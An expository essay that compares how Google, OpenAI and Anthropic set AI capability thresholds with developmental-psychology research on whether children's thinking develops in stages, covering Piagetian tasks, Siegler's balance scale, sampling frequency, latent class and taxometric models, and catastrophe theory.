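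In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). TCLs are meant to help the company spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). So far there are two, one for stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and one for weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the weapons TCL separately from the weapons CCL.

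The two weapons levels show how Google chooses where to set a threshold. Both concern help for people with low to medium resources, but the TCL applies if the resulting attacks could do significant harm, and the CCL applies if the harm could be severe. Harm can fall anywhere between significant and severe, and Google does not claim that a model has to work differently to cause more of it.

Google also sets an alert threshold below each CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google may adjust this threshold if faster progress makes the safety margin too thin, or if a model triggers the alert while still far from the CCL. The alert threshold is clearly a convention, since it depends on the testing schedule, and it is more useful because Google can move it.

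### How fast is too fast?

All three companies worry that AI could speed up AI research until people can no longer keep up with the risks, but they set their thresholds for this at quite different points.

For its Critical level, OpenAI requires either a research agent better than any human scientist or AI that brings about a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold at double the normal rate of progress. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or about 81-fold. Google, as Rijo quotes it, gives no number and requires only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

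If research sped up steadily, it could cross Anthropic's twofold threshold well before it reached OpenAI's fivefold one. If both companies had measured the same boundary, their numbers would be close, as two laboratories' measurements of the boiling point of water are. Such different standards for much the same danger suggest that each company chose its number by judgement. There may still be a real boundary somewhere in the range, but neither company seems to have set its threshold by finding one.

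Anthropic's wording does point to a real boundary, though an unusual one. Its threshold is meant to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The doubling counts only if it plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to cause further acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

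Feedback of this kind can have a tipping point. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly fewer than one other atom to split, and grows if it causes slightly more than one, though the fuel is almost the same in both cases. Similarly, a small gain in a model's research skill might be enough to make acceleration sustain itself. The sudden change would then be in the research process, and the model's skill could still have grown smoothly. There is also no reason for the tipping point to fall exactly where the rate of progress has doubled. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

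A company can also meet the threshold when it expects the doubling but has not yet observed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. That determination may be useful as a warning, but it cannot describe a change in an existing model.

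### The schemes against the checklist

The table compares the wording of each scheme with the five properties of a stage. "No claim" means that the scheme's definitions do not assert the property, though AI systems may or may not have it.

| | Levels of AGI | OECD indicators | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Five, plus "No AI" | Five for each of nine abilities | Two thresholds in each of three categories | Four thresholds, with no grouping into levels | Five Critical and two Tracked levels |
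| Basis | Mostly percentiles of skilled adults | Descriptions of what systems can do | Help to attackers, unaided tasks, pace of research | Help to attackers, how people use the system, pace of research | Abilities needed to cause a given harm |
| Abruptness | No claim | No claim | No claim | Hinted at for the pace of research | No claim |
| Concurrence | A condition for the "general" label | No claim | No claim | Denied in 2025 | No claim |
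| Fixed order | Forced by the percentiles | Built into each scale | Largely forced in cybersecurity, open in biology | Open for the two weapons thresholds | Forced between the two weapons levels |
| Difference in kind | No claim | Descriptions may suggest one | Claimed for the threat | Hinted at for the research process | No claim |
| Independently measured cause | None | None | None | None for a model's abilities | None |

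In biology, the order in which models reach the thresholds could be informative because the definitions do not fix it. A model could conceivably help an expert design a new weapon, which is one route to OpenAI's Critical level, and still miss the High threshold because it cannot talk a beginner through basic laboratory work. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds also allow this. If models from many companies all reached the novice threshold first, that pattern would need an explanation, whereas in cybersecurity the definitions already explain most of the order.

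The causal condition in Anthropic's research threshold is also weaker than it may look. Anthropic has to find it plausible that automation caused the faster progress, but it doesn't have to establish how the models acquired their research skill.

### Two criticisms from 2026

Aguilera Briones argues that definitions of AGI leave unstated the choices that determine whether a system qualifies. For instance, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help they get. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles or the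 ability to learn new skills, and the result under economic definitions was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

From this, Aguilera Briones concludes that leading definitions measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one. Definitions alone cannot establish this, because different quantities can track the same thing. The length of a mercury column and the resistance of a wire, for example, both track temperature. Data are needed to show whether task performance and learning ability in AI also track something in common. The verdicts are less solid than the general argument, because one author chose the definitions and did all the scoring.

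The point about hidden choices also applies to company thresholds, although Aguilera Briones does not score them. Someone has to decide how much is enough to count as "significantly help", "highly dangerous" or "substantially accelerating". Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. More precise wording would make the thresholds easier to apply, but it would not make them real boundaries like the boiling point of water, which existed before anyone could measure it. Even a fairly precise threshold such as "double the rate of progress" is still a choice.

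Aguilera Briones also asks who writes a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that something meets it and who may revise it. In the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developer does most of this itself. Who sets a threshold and who can change it matter much more when the threshold is a convention, because outsiders can't check the company's claim by looking for a real boundary.

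Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, object to psychological vocabulary itself. They argue that words such as "learning", "memory" and "trust" carry assumptions about people that do not hold for AI agents, including the assumption that an agent matures through experience towards greater integration and self-government. In their view, AI instead scales "horizontally", gaining parameters and producing more sophisticated outputs while its architecture stays the same. An organisation that mistakes this scaling for maturation may give an agent more freedom than is justified.

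Their warning about trust is sound. A child who reasons better may also be ready for more responsibility, but a high score in cybersecurity does not show whether a model will use the skill well. The company frameworks mostly avoid confusing capability with trustworthiness, because they apply tighter controls at higher levels. The risk of confusion is greater with labels like "Competent" and "Expert", which sound like professional qualifications.

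The claim about horizontal scaling is weaker. A system can change in kind while its architecture stays the same, just as water can become ice without its molecules changing. Lasser-Chere and colleagues also limit their case to agents already in use, whose weights are fixed, and accept that training transforms a model's structure. They justify this limit by arguing that governance applies at the point of use. But OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, when a model's weights are changing and developmental questions are easiest to defend.

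## What close observation of children found

Conservation is a good place to look for concurrence, the arrival of a stage's abilities at about the same time, because the reasoning looks the same whatever the material. Yet Piaget reported long gaps between one kind of conservation and the next. According to *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* (Gelman and Baillargeon, 1983), he held that children do not conserve number before age 6 or 7, the amount of a substance before 8, or weight before 10. So a child may be sure for two years that a flattened ball of clay contains the same amount of clay while doubting that it weighs the same. Fischer and Bullock put volume after weight. In the volume test, the child has to say whether a reshaped ball of clay would still displace as much water.

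Piaget attributed these gaps, or décalages, to some properties being harder to reason about than others. For instance, a child can count the objects in a row but can't see weight. This is plausible, but he had no way to predict the size of a gap, and Fischer and Bullock report that he eventually said such unevenness was impossible to explain.

Children who are ahead on one task are usually not ahead on all the others. In 1969, Adrien Pinard and Monique Laurendeau reported poor correlations among tasks assumed to belong to one stage, which Barrouillet counts as part of what undermined Piaget's structures. Gelman and Baillargeon review many similar results. For example, Read Tuddenham found a correlation of only 0.28 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) between ordering objects by size and working out that A is longer than C because A is longer than B and B is longer than C. Both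 tasks are supposed to draw on the same grasp of order. In another study, of 408 children, 134 could put a set of objects in order but only 41 could restore the order after the experimenter had mixed them up.

Some of the correlations are higher. In 1974 Hamel found values of 0.50 to 0.80 among several tests of number. But none of these tests was significantly related to class inclusion, in which a child looks at six roses and four tulips and says whether there are more roses or more flowers. Piaget had argued that children build their idea of number partly out of their ability to classify. But most children conserve number by 6 or 7 and do not reliably answer the flower question correctly until 9 or 10.

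Age can inflate correlations, as Fischer's shoe-size example showed. *Discontinuities in Development* points out that correlations can also vanish, because once every child gets full marks on an addition test, the scores can no longer correlate with anything. Following the same children to see what each one masters first is more informative. Tomlinson-Keasey and colleagues did this with 38 children. Thirteen passed class inclusion before they conserved amount, 12 passed it afterwards, and 13 passed both at the same testing session. We would expect roughly this pattern if neither ability depended on the other.

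Like Lourenço and Machado after them, Gelman and Baillargeon do not think such gaps refute Piaget, but they conclude that no single task can show what stage a child is in. Psychologists had often given children one conservation test, labelled them "concrete operational", and then related the label to memory or schoolwork.

### How the choice of task moves a boundary

The age at which an ability appears also depends on how psychologists test for it. Piaget and Inhelder showed children a model of three mountains, put a doll at various points around it, and asked them to choose the picture that matched the doll's view. Children under 6 tended to choose the picture of their own view, and Piaget concluded that they could not imagine any other.

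Helene Borke repeated this in 1975 but let children answer by turning a duplicate of the model. With the same mountains, 3-year-olds were right 42% of the time and 4-year-olds 67%. They did much better with scenes of familiar toys, such as a sailboat on a lake. Other researchers used simpler tasks. One team held up a card with a different picture on each side and asked children, "What do you see?" and "What do I see?" All the 3-year-olds answered correctly, and so did half of the 2-year-olds. In another experiment, toddlers had to show an adult a photograph stuck to the inside bottom of a hollow cube. Almost all those aged 2 or over turned the opening away from themselves and towards the adult.

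Flavell distinguished two abilities involved in taking another person's point of view. The first is knowing what someone else can see, which children have in a basic form by age 2. The second is knowing how it looks from where that person is, which keeps improving well into the school years. When children pass an easier task at a younger age, the task may have removed a distraction, in which case the younger age is right, or it may test a smaller ability. Psychologists have to work out which before they can say that Piaget got the age wrong.

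The same question arises about appearance and reality. Noba describes a 1969 study in which Rheta DeVries let children pet a cat named Maynard, then put a dog mask on him. Most 3-year-olds now said Maynard was a dog, with a dog's bones and stomach, while 6-year-olds were not fooled. However, when Flavell and two colleagues put white paper behind pink plastic, more than half of the 3-year-olds could say that the paper looked pink but was really white. Children may find it easier to understand that a colour is only apparent than that an animal's insides stay the same when its face changes.

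In other cases only the words differed. Ellen Markman gave 4- and 5-year-olds the usual number-conservation task, but she called the objects "soldiers" or "trees" with some children and "an army" or "a forest" with others. The children who heard the ordinary plurals did poorly. Those who heard the collective nouns got 3.2 out of 4 right on average and could explain their answers. Both groups watched the same rows spread out, so the first group can't have failed simply because they couldn't look past appearances.

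The way children are asked to answer also affects what a study finds. On one version of Piaget's account, young children fail to conserve because they attend to only one dimension, such as the height of the water. Norman Anderson and Diane Cuneo showed children rectangular cookies of various heights and widths and had them point to a place on a long rod, between a sad face and a happy face, to show how pleased a child would be to eat each one. The ratings of 5-year-olds depended on both dimensions, which a question with only three possible answers would have hidden. Cuneo later found the same in 3- and 4-year-olds. The children seemed to be adding height and width, which is the wrong way to work out an area.

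Experimenters can sometimes bring back a lost ability. Babies held upright with their feet on the ground make stepping movements until they are about 2 months old, then stop quite suddenly. Macmillan explains that their weight has outgrown their leg strength. Both change gradually. The same babies step again when held in a tank of water, which makes their legs easier to lift.

In 1967 Jacques Mehler and Thomas Bever showed children two rows of four clay pellets, added two pellets to one row, and rearranged the rows so that the row of six was sometimes the shorter. The youngest children, not much over 2, still picked the row of six as having more. Slightly older children did worse, and the ability came back at around 4. There was no dip when the pellets were replaced with sweets. Piaget objected that the experiment had nothing to do with conservation, since the experimenter had changed the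 number, and Barrouillet reports that Mehler and Bever agreed. The result still shows that an ability can decline for a while before it recovers, which a researcher who tested only at 2 and 5 would miss.

Gelman and Baillargeon concluded that the evidence no longer supported a major qualitative shift between Piaget's second and third stages. In *The Development of Size Sequencing Skills*, McGonigle-Chalmers and Kusel (2019) still argue for a discontinuity in a narrower area, how children order objects by size, because children don't spontaneously arrange a set from smallest to largest, or the reverse, until about age 7. A discontinuity in one skill is compatible with Gelman and Baillargeon's proposal that each area of thought develops in its own way.

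### Siegler's balance scale

The American psychologist Robert Siegler designed problems whose pattern of right and wrong answers would reveal the method a child was using. In his balance-scale task, first published in 1976, a beam has pegs at equal distances on either side of a pivot. The experimenter places weights on the pegs while something holds the beam still, and the child predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. Siegler proposed that children go through four rules, which Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, treat as a series of changes in what children believe about the scale:

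- Rule I: the side with more weights goes down. If the numbers are equal, the beam balances.
- Rule II: the same, except that if the numbers are equal, the side whose weights are further out goes down.
- Rule III: consider both weight and distance every time, and guess if they point in opposite directions.
- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance on each side and compare.

Suppose there are three weights on the second peg to the left and three on the fourth peg to the right. A child using Rule I sees three against three and predicts that the beam will balance. A child using Rule II sees that the numbers are equal, compares the distances, and correctly predicts that the right side will go down, since 3 × 4 is greater than 3 × 2. If there were four weights on the left instead, both children would say "left", and the experimenter couldn't tell which rule each was using.

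The rules also predict that some children will get worse as they learn more. If four weights are on the second peg to the left and one is on the fourth peg to the right, the left side goes down, because 4 × 2 is more than 1 × 4. Children on Rule I get this right without thinking about distance. Children on Rule III see that weight favours the left and distance favours the right, so they guess, and are right about a third of the time. This drop is hard to explain if older children are just better at the same thing. The task therefore gives good evidence of a difference in kind, provided that the experimenter scores each type of problem separately, because a total score would average out the drop.

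It is weaker evidence for stages in any fuller sense. People do not reliably reach Rule IV as they grow up, since in several experiments, including Siegler's, only about a fifth of adults gave answers that fitted it. The four rules also do not show how quickly a child moves from one to the next. Jansen and van der Maas later looked for hysteresis in the switch between rules. Schapiro and McClelland's *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* reproduced the change from Rule I to Rule II in a neural network that changes continuously. Schapiro also argues that most children become sensitive to distance gradually, with larger changes in a few.

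### Watching a change as it happens

To find out how a child gets from one way of thinking to another, researchers have to observe the child during the change. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky complained around 1930 that tests spaced far apart show only the stable end points of development, which he called "fossilised". He proposed what psychologists now call the microgenetic method, in which a researcher tests the same child many times, from before the change until the new behaviour is stable. The sessions are close together relative to the speed of the change.

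Close observation shows that children often hold two ideas at once. Before they understand what an equals sign means, many children give a wrong answer to a problem like 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5. In *Sampling Development*, Adolph and Robinson (2011) describe a short period in which a child says the wrong answer aloud while her hands indicate the right one. Children benefit most from teaching during this period. A test that recorded only spoken answers would not distinguish these children from those with no grasp of the right answer.

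In Siegler's "overlapping waves" account, this coexistence is normal. A child learning to add 3 and 9 might count up from one, start at nine and count on three more, or remember that the answer is 12. She may use all three methods in the same week, and even different ones for the same sum on different days. Over months or years she counts from one less often and remembers the answer more often, so a chart of each method's use looks like a series of overlapping waves. Stage theories predict something closer to a staircase, with each method replacing the one before it.

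Two properties on the checklist for stages, a difference in kind and an abrupt change, don't always occur together. Remembering an answer is a different process from counting it out, but a child moves gradually from mostly counting to mostly remembering. Averages can conceal this. If she takes ten seconds when she counts and two when she remembers, an average of six seconds describes neither process. Siegler warned in 1987 about averaging over strategies in children's addition.

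With this method, children may learn from the tests or get bored. Researchers can check for these effects by testing a comparison group less often. Deciding how often to test is harder, because it depends on how fast the child is changing, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

### What happens when researchers look less often

Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) tackled this by starting with daily records and then removing most of them. For *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, the parents of 11 infants filled in a daily checklist of 32 skills, from before the babies could do any of them until some weeks after they could walk. Each skill had a definite criterion. "Standing", for example, meant balancing upright for at least three seconds without holding on. After excluding records with too many missing days, the team had 261 daily series, each following one skill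 in one infant.

They then simulated a researcher who visits every second day, every third day, and so on up to every 31 days, using every possible starting day. For the days between visits, they assumed that nothing had changed since the last visit.

In the full daily records, only 15.7% of the series showed a single change. The rest switched back and forth 3 to 72 times, with an average of 13, before the skill settled. One baby stood every day after standing for the first time, while another switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks.

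| How often the skill was checked | Average number of changes seen per series | Variable series that looked like one step |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 11.74 | None |
| Weekly | 2.51 | 51.2% |
| Monthly | 1.20 | 91.4% |

With monthly visits, 92.7% of all the series seemed to be single steps. Even checking every two days instead of daily cut the sensitivity to these changes from 100% to 57%.

Suppose, for example, that a baby stands on days 10, 13, 14 and 17, and then every day from day 20. Her parents, who watch her daily, see seven changes between standing and not standing. A researcher who visits on days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29 records "no, no, no, yes, yes" and concludes that she learned to stand all at once before day 22. A researcher who visits only on days 1 and 31 also sees a single change, but dates it even later.

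Less frequent observation also made the estimated onset dates less accurate. Because the skills came and went, the team defined onset with a running score that rose on days when the baby showed the skill and fell on days when she did not. They also shuffled the days within two-week blocks to create more series, which alone moved the estimated onset by about 4 days. Weekly checks raised the average error to about 6 days, and checks every 30 days raised it to about 15. At 30-day intervals, 59% of the estimates were too late and 37.5% were off by more than two weeks. The worst error was 109 days.

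The sample was only eleven babies, and eight of them had parents who were professors or doctoral students in psychology or anthropology, which probably helped the record-keeping. Parents may have misjudged some days, but a parent who has just seen her baby stand is more likely to imagine it again the next day than to overlook it, so such errors would make the records look steadier than the babies were. In a separate study of 95 parents with less specialised backgrounds, researchers' home visits agreed with the diaries on 11 of 12 measures. The argument about sampling applies to any skill that comes and goes, but the percentages describe babies' movements, and it is less certain how far they carry over to thinking.

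The team attributes the back-and-forth to babies working close to their limits. As a baby's best performance approaches three seconds of standing, she will manage it on good days and miss it on bad ones. If so, her strength and balance may have been growing quite smoothly, and the parents saw a gradual gain passing a fixed mark. Monthly visits would make this gain look like a leap.

Infrequent measurement blurred the jumps in the child's height chart, but it makes a yes-or-no skill seem to appear abruptly because the checks miss its reversals. Threshold decisions about AI models are especially prone to showing a sudden change where there was none, because they rest on a yes-or-no verdict and the tests can be months apart. Measuring too often is easier to correct than measuring too rarely, because a researcher can smooth extra observations but cannot recover what happened between visits.

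Close measurement sometimes also reveals a cause. Adolph and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers measured leg growth in lambs every 167 seconds for three weeks. About 90% of the growth occurred while the lambs were lying down, although they spent only a little over half their time lying down. This suggested that taking the load off a bone lets it lengthen, a link that monthly measurements could not have revealed.

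### What other designs can show

Most developmental research still compares groups of children of different ages, because this is quicker than following the same children as they grow. Such comparisons can establish that 7-year-olds usually conserve number and 4-year-olds usually do not. Wohlwill (1970), in *The Age Variable in Psychological Research*, objected that they measure differences between ages rather than changes with age. To infer change from these differences, researchers have to assume that today's younger children will come to perform as the older ones do now, and even then they do not learn how individual children develop along the way. In *Relation between hand function and gross motor function in full term infants*, average motor scores rose clearly between the fifth and seventh months, but the charts of individual babies had peaks and valleys at different ages.

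Following the same children over time solves part of this problem, and fitting curves to their growth can show whether a jump occurred. Many psychologists believed that toddlers go through a "naming explosion" at about 18 months, when they know around 50 words, and devised theories of the mental change behind it. Ganger and Brent tested this in 2004 by fitting two curves to the growth of individual children's vocabularies. One curve had a distinct shift from a slow rate to a fast one, and the other sped up steadily. The steady curve fitted most of the children better, so most of them showed no sudden change for the theories to explain. Other jumps have held up better. Macmillan mentions that babies of about 3 months go from almost no binocular depth perception to an adult level within a week or two.

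Training experiments can provide evidence about causes. At 6 months, but not at 4, babies look ahead to where a moving object will emerge from behind a screen. Briefly watching the object move without a screen gets 4-month-olds to look ahead too, but does not help 6-month-olds. So experience can produce the change, but the experiment does not show whether it usually does so at home, or whether the change ordinarily takes a day or two months.

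### Fischer's spurts

The best case for something stage-like in these observations comes from Kurt Fischer, who thought that most researchers had been measuring the wrong thing, because children left to themselves seldom do their best. To find people's optimal level, or upper limit, he tested them on familiar material with support. For instance, an adult might show them the key parts of a good answer just before they tried. With support, he reported, abilities spurted when a new level emerged and then plateaued while people extended the new skill to other areas. Without support, the same abilities grew more smoothly.

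In ASCD's *Growth Cycles of Brain and Mind*, Fischer writes that the spurts occur in most areas of skill but at different ages, so a child's understanding of space might jump some time before her understanding of music. King and Kitchener (2021) questioned hundreds of adolescents and adults about controversial problems with no agreed solution and found a sequence in how people justify their judgements. They connect this sequence with Fischer's levels and, like him, think that a person's reasoning covers a range of stages at any one time, depending on the problem and the help available.

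This would explain why the two sides kept getting different results. If a child's limit rises in jumps but her everyday performance depends on mood, practice and interest, ordinary testing will still produce smooth curves. AI evaluators face a similar choice when they decide how much prompting and which tools to give a model.

The spurt in supported scores could also come from the way help works, rather than from a reorganisation of the child's thinking. Help is useful only to someone who is nearly able to do the task. Suppose that a child's understanding improves steadily, but a demonstration is worthless to her until she can follow most of it. Her supported score will stay low for a long time and then rise sharply once she can follow, while her unaided score lags behind and rises gradually. Researchers could test the two explanations by varying the amount of help. If her thinking is reorganising,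 the spurt should come at about the same age whether the hint is strong or weak, but if the spurt comes from the help, a stronger hint should make it come earlier.

Tests given a year apart can't show whether a steep rise in supported scores took a week or the whole year. Only frequent testing can show this, but frequent testing with support is very close to teaching, so a study that tried to time a spurt precisely might well cause it.

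## Statistical tests that tell categories from a continuum

Following individual children closely is slow, so psychologists have also looked for signs of stages in the scores of large groups. If every child is in either one stage or the next, few children should score in between, and a chart of their scores should have two humps. Scores on conservation tests have this shape. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995) point out in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* that other sets of equally difficult yes-or-no questions produce scores with a single hump, so the two humps seem to need a special explanation.

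### How one peak becomes two

A simple calculation shows why they may not. Suppose that ability in a population follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person's chance of passing any item on a test is the logistic function of five times their ability θ:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5θ))

Someone of average ability passes half the items. Someone at 0.6 passes about 95% of them, and someone at −0.6 passes about 5%. These two people are fairly close in ability, since more than a quarter of the population is above 0.6 and more than a quarter is below −0.6. About 56% of people can expect to pass fewer than 5% or more than 95% of the items, and only about 6% can expect to pass between 40% and 60%. The distribution of scores therefore has two peaks with few scores between them, even though the distribution of ability has only one peak.

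The humps appear because the 5 makes the items very good at separating people just above average from people just below it. If we replace the 5 with a 1, the humps disappear and 31% of people score between 40% and 60%. The humps would also disappear if the items varied in difficulty about as much as the people vary in ability, because the scores would be spread almost evenly. A conservation test with several nearly identical pourings is likely to produce two humps in this way, since a child who understands one pouring will probably get the rest right too.

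Distinct categories can also produce a single hump. Two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves with the same spread will do so unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The number of humps alone therefore doesn't show whether categories exist. Van der Maas and Molenaar themselves treat two humps as necessary but not sufficient for a sudden transition.

### Hidden groups and hidden scales

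A better approach is to express both explanations as statistical models and compare how well they predict people's answers. *Assessing Agreement between Multiple Raters with Missing Rating Information*, which concerns pathologists who grade breast tumours, defines both kinds of model. A latent trait model assumes that each case has a position on an unobserved continuous scale. A latent class model assumes that each case belongs to one of several unobserved groups, and that each group has its own probability of each possible answer.

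The Rasch model, the simplest latent trait model for tests, puts people's ability and items' difficulty on the same scale. It belongs to a family called item response theory. The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))). A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a person one unit above it has a 73% chance. In a latent class model, by contrast, two people in the same group have the same chance of success on any given item, even if their scores differ.

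Researchers usually compare such models with a measure like the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower, and therefore better, when a model fits the data closely and has few numbers to estimate. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* applies this to two questionnaires. On a scale of extraversion, a model with a single continuous trait had a BIC of 10,063 with 35 estimated numbers, while the best latent class model, with three groups, had a BIC of 10,464 with 86. The items in the other questionnaire were deliberately meaningless, yet there the model with groups fitted better than the one with a continuous trait. Those groups presumably reflect how people fill in questionnaires. A researcher who finds groups in the data therefore still has to find out what they represent.

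Sometimes comparing the two models can't show which is right, because both predict exactly the same results. Suppose we give the population from the earlier example just three questions. About 39% of people will get all three right, 39% will get none right, 11% will get one and 11% will get two. A population with only two kinds of people, in equal numbers, would produce the same results if one kind passed each question 91.8% of the time and the other 8.2%. Even testing a million people would therefore not reveal which population we had.

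With four questions, the predictions differ: nearly 8% of people get exactly two answers right in the continuous population, compared with a little over 3% in the two-group population. But adding a third group can restore the match for tests of up to five questions, and a fourth can restore it for up to seven. An analyst who can keep adding groups can always imitate a continuum, so the result depends on having enough questions and on how heavily the comparison penalises extra groups.

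Jansen and van der Maas tested Siegler's balance-scale rules in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997). Siegler had assigned children to rules with an arbitrary cut-off, whereas latent class analysis can test how many rules are needed to explain their answers. In data from 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8, they found groups that answered according to rules, though some of the rules were not Siegler's and none was the correct rule for solving the task. The rules children used while moving from one rule to another were hard to identify. The latent class models did not fit answers from a small neural network that learns gradually, which is some reassurance that the method does not find rules in everything.

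### Models with both groups and a scale

A model can also combine groups with a scale. *Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development* uses a factor mixture model, which sorts people into groups but lets them vary by degree within each group. The paper also cites a warning that if groups overlap, there may be no correct number of them.

Mark Wilson's saltus model of 1989, named after the Latin for "leap", adapts this idea to development. Each child belongs to one of several groups, and the Rasch model applies within each group. The researcher sorts the items into types, and when a child moves up a group, every item of a certain type becomes easier or harder by the same amount. Suppose problems about distance have a difficulty of 2 for the lower group. A child in that group with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of solving one. If such problems are three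 units easier for the upper group, a child there with the same ability has a 73% chance, even though the two children do equally well on other types of problem.

Saltus can therefore detect a change in the relative difficulty of tasks at a boundary, which a single scale of ability would miss. It can also represent the balance-scale problems that children get worse at when they start to consider distance. Van der Maas and Molenaar object that saltus is not strictly a model of discontinuous change, because the chance of success may accelerate as ability grows but does not jump.

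### Taxometrics

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometrics to determine whether people differ in degree or in kind. Meehl suspected that people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a distinct category, or "taxon".

Taxometric procedures look for patterns that a mixture of two groups would leave in the data. One of them sorts the cases by one variable and measures how strongly two others are related in each slice. Suppose we know the height, shoe size and voice pitch of a thousand adults, but not their sex. Nearly all the very short people are women, and among them shoe size and pitch are hardly related. People of medium height include many men and many women, so among them larger shoes tend to go with deeper voices. The relation between shoe size and pitch therefore peaks in the middle of the height range. We would not expect such a peak on a continuum, with no groups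 to mix.

Researchers used to judge the shape of these curves by eye, but since 2007 they have been able to compare them with simulated curves. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, for example, simulated one population of 100,000 with categories and another with a continuum, both with the same skew and correlations as the real data. It then drew 100 samples from each population, all the same size as the real sample. An index from 0 to 1 shows which set of simulated curves the real curve resembles more. Values above 0.55 favour categories, values below 0.45 favour a continuum, and values in between are ambiguous. In tests on data of known structure, the index averaged over several procedures was correct 99.4% of the time.

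*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) collected 317 findings that used this index, mostly about personality and mental disorders. About 76% favoured a continuum, 17% favoured categories and 8% were ambiguous. None of the 17 subject areas clearly supported categories overall, and mental disorders were not significantly more categorical than ordinary differences between people.

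By contrast, 58% of findings from studies without the simulations favoured categories. Meehl's own subject was schizotypy, the personality traits associated with schizophrenia. On that subject, 29 of the 33 findings that did not use the index supported a category, compared with only one of the 11 that did. Decades of apparently consistent evidence for categories seem to have come largely from the way researchers read their graphs.

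The tests supported a few categories. Haslam and colleagues list alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia as plausible candidates, along with biological sex, an expected result. Most of these findings had been replicated only once.

The case for autism as a category is weaker than the list suggests. *Categories or dimensions?*, a critical review of taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders, warns about studies that merge patients recruited from clinics with participants recruited elsewhere. Such samples contain too few people in the middle, so a continuum can look like two groups. The review found a marked risk of this in the studies that supported a category of autism. Haslam and colleagues found no clear effect of merged samples across the whole literature, but that average doesn't rule out an effect in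 a particular study.

These results concern differences between people, mostly adults, not stages of thinking. They are still a good reason to start by expecting a continuum, because psychologists who looked for hidden categories usually did not find them once they had a fair comparison.

### How gradual causes can produce a jump

Neither saltus nor taxometrics can show how an individual moves from one state to another. In 1992 van der Maas and Molenaar proposed a model of that movement based on catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that explains how gradual changes in causes can have sudden effects.

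The model has one behaviour, x, such as how far a child leans towards the answer "the same amount", and two causes, a and b. The cause a pushes x up or down, and b determines whether intermediate values of x are stable. The behaviour settles where

x³ − bx − a = 0

We can picture x as the position of a ball on a hilly track whose height is x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax. The solutions of the equation are the points where the track is level. If b is zero or negative, the track has one valley, which moves smoothly as a changes. If b is positive and 27a² is less than 4b³, the track has two valleys with a hill between them, and the ball can rest in either valley.

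With b = 3, there are two valleys whenever a is between −2 and 2:

| a | Lower valley (x) | Upper valley (x) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | None |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | None | 2.10 |

Suppose that a starts at −3 and rises slowly. The ball stays in the lower valley as its position x creeps up from −2.10 to −1. When a reaches 2, the lower valley flattens out and the ball rolls to x = 2, in the upper valley. If a then falls, the ball stays in the upper valley until a reaches −2, where x drops from 1 to −2. This gap between the two switching points is called hysteresis. Because of it, when a is between −2 and 2, we need to know where the ball was before to tell which valley it is in.

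Van der Maas and Molenaar proposed that two opposing influences affect a child's answer in a conservation task: the misleading appearance of the taller glass and the child's growing capacity to reason. If both are weak, the child guesses. If one is much stronger than the other, she gives the answer it favours. If both are strong, either answer can be stable, and the child is in transition. The same equation therefore allows some children to change smoothly and others to jump. *Kinds versus continua* (Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point about mental disorders, which may be continuous for some people and categorical for others.

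The model predicts several signs of a transition:

- **Two humps:** scores gather around the two valleys.
- **An empty middle:** few individuals have intermediate scores, because the hill between the valleys is unstable.
- **A sudden jump:** a small change in a cause produces a large change in behaviour.
- **Hysteresis:** the switch up and the switch down happen at different points.
- **Slow recovery:** close to a jump, the valley is shallow, so the system takes longer to settle after a disturbance. In the example with b = 3, a ball in the lower valley returns about five times more slowly when a is 1.9 than when a is 0.

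Two humps and a sudden jump are weak evidence, since a fast but continuous rise can produce both. Van der Maas and Molenaar considered hysteresis much stronger evidence, along with divergence, in which individuals who started out almost alike end up in different valleys as b increases.

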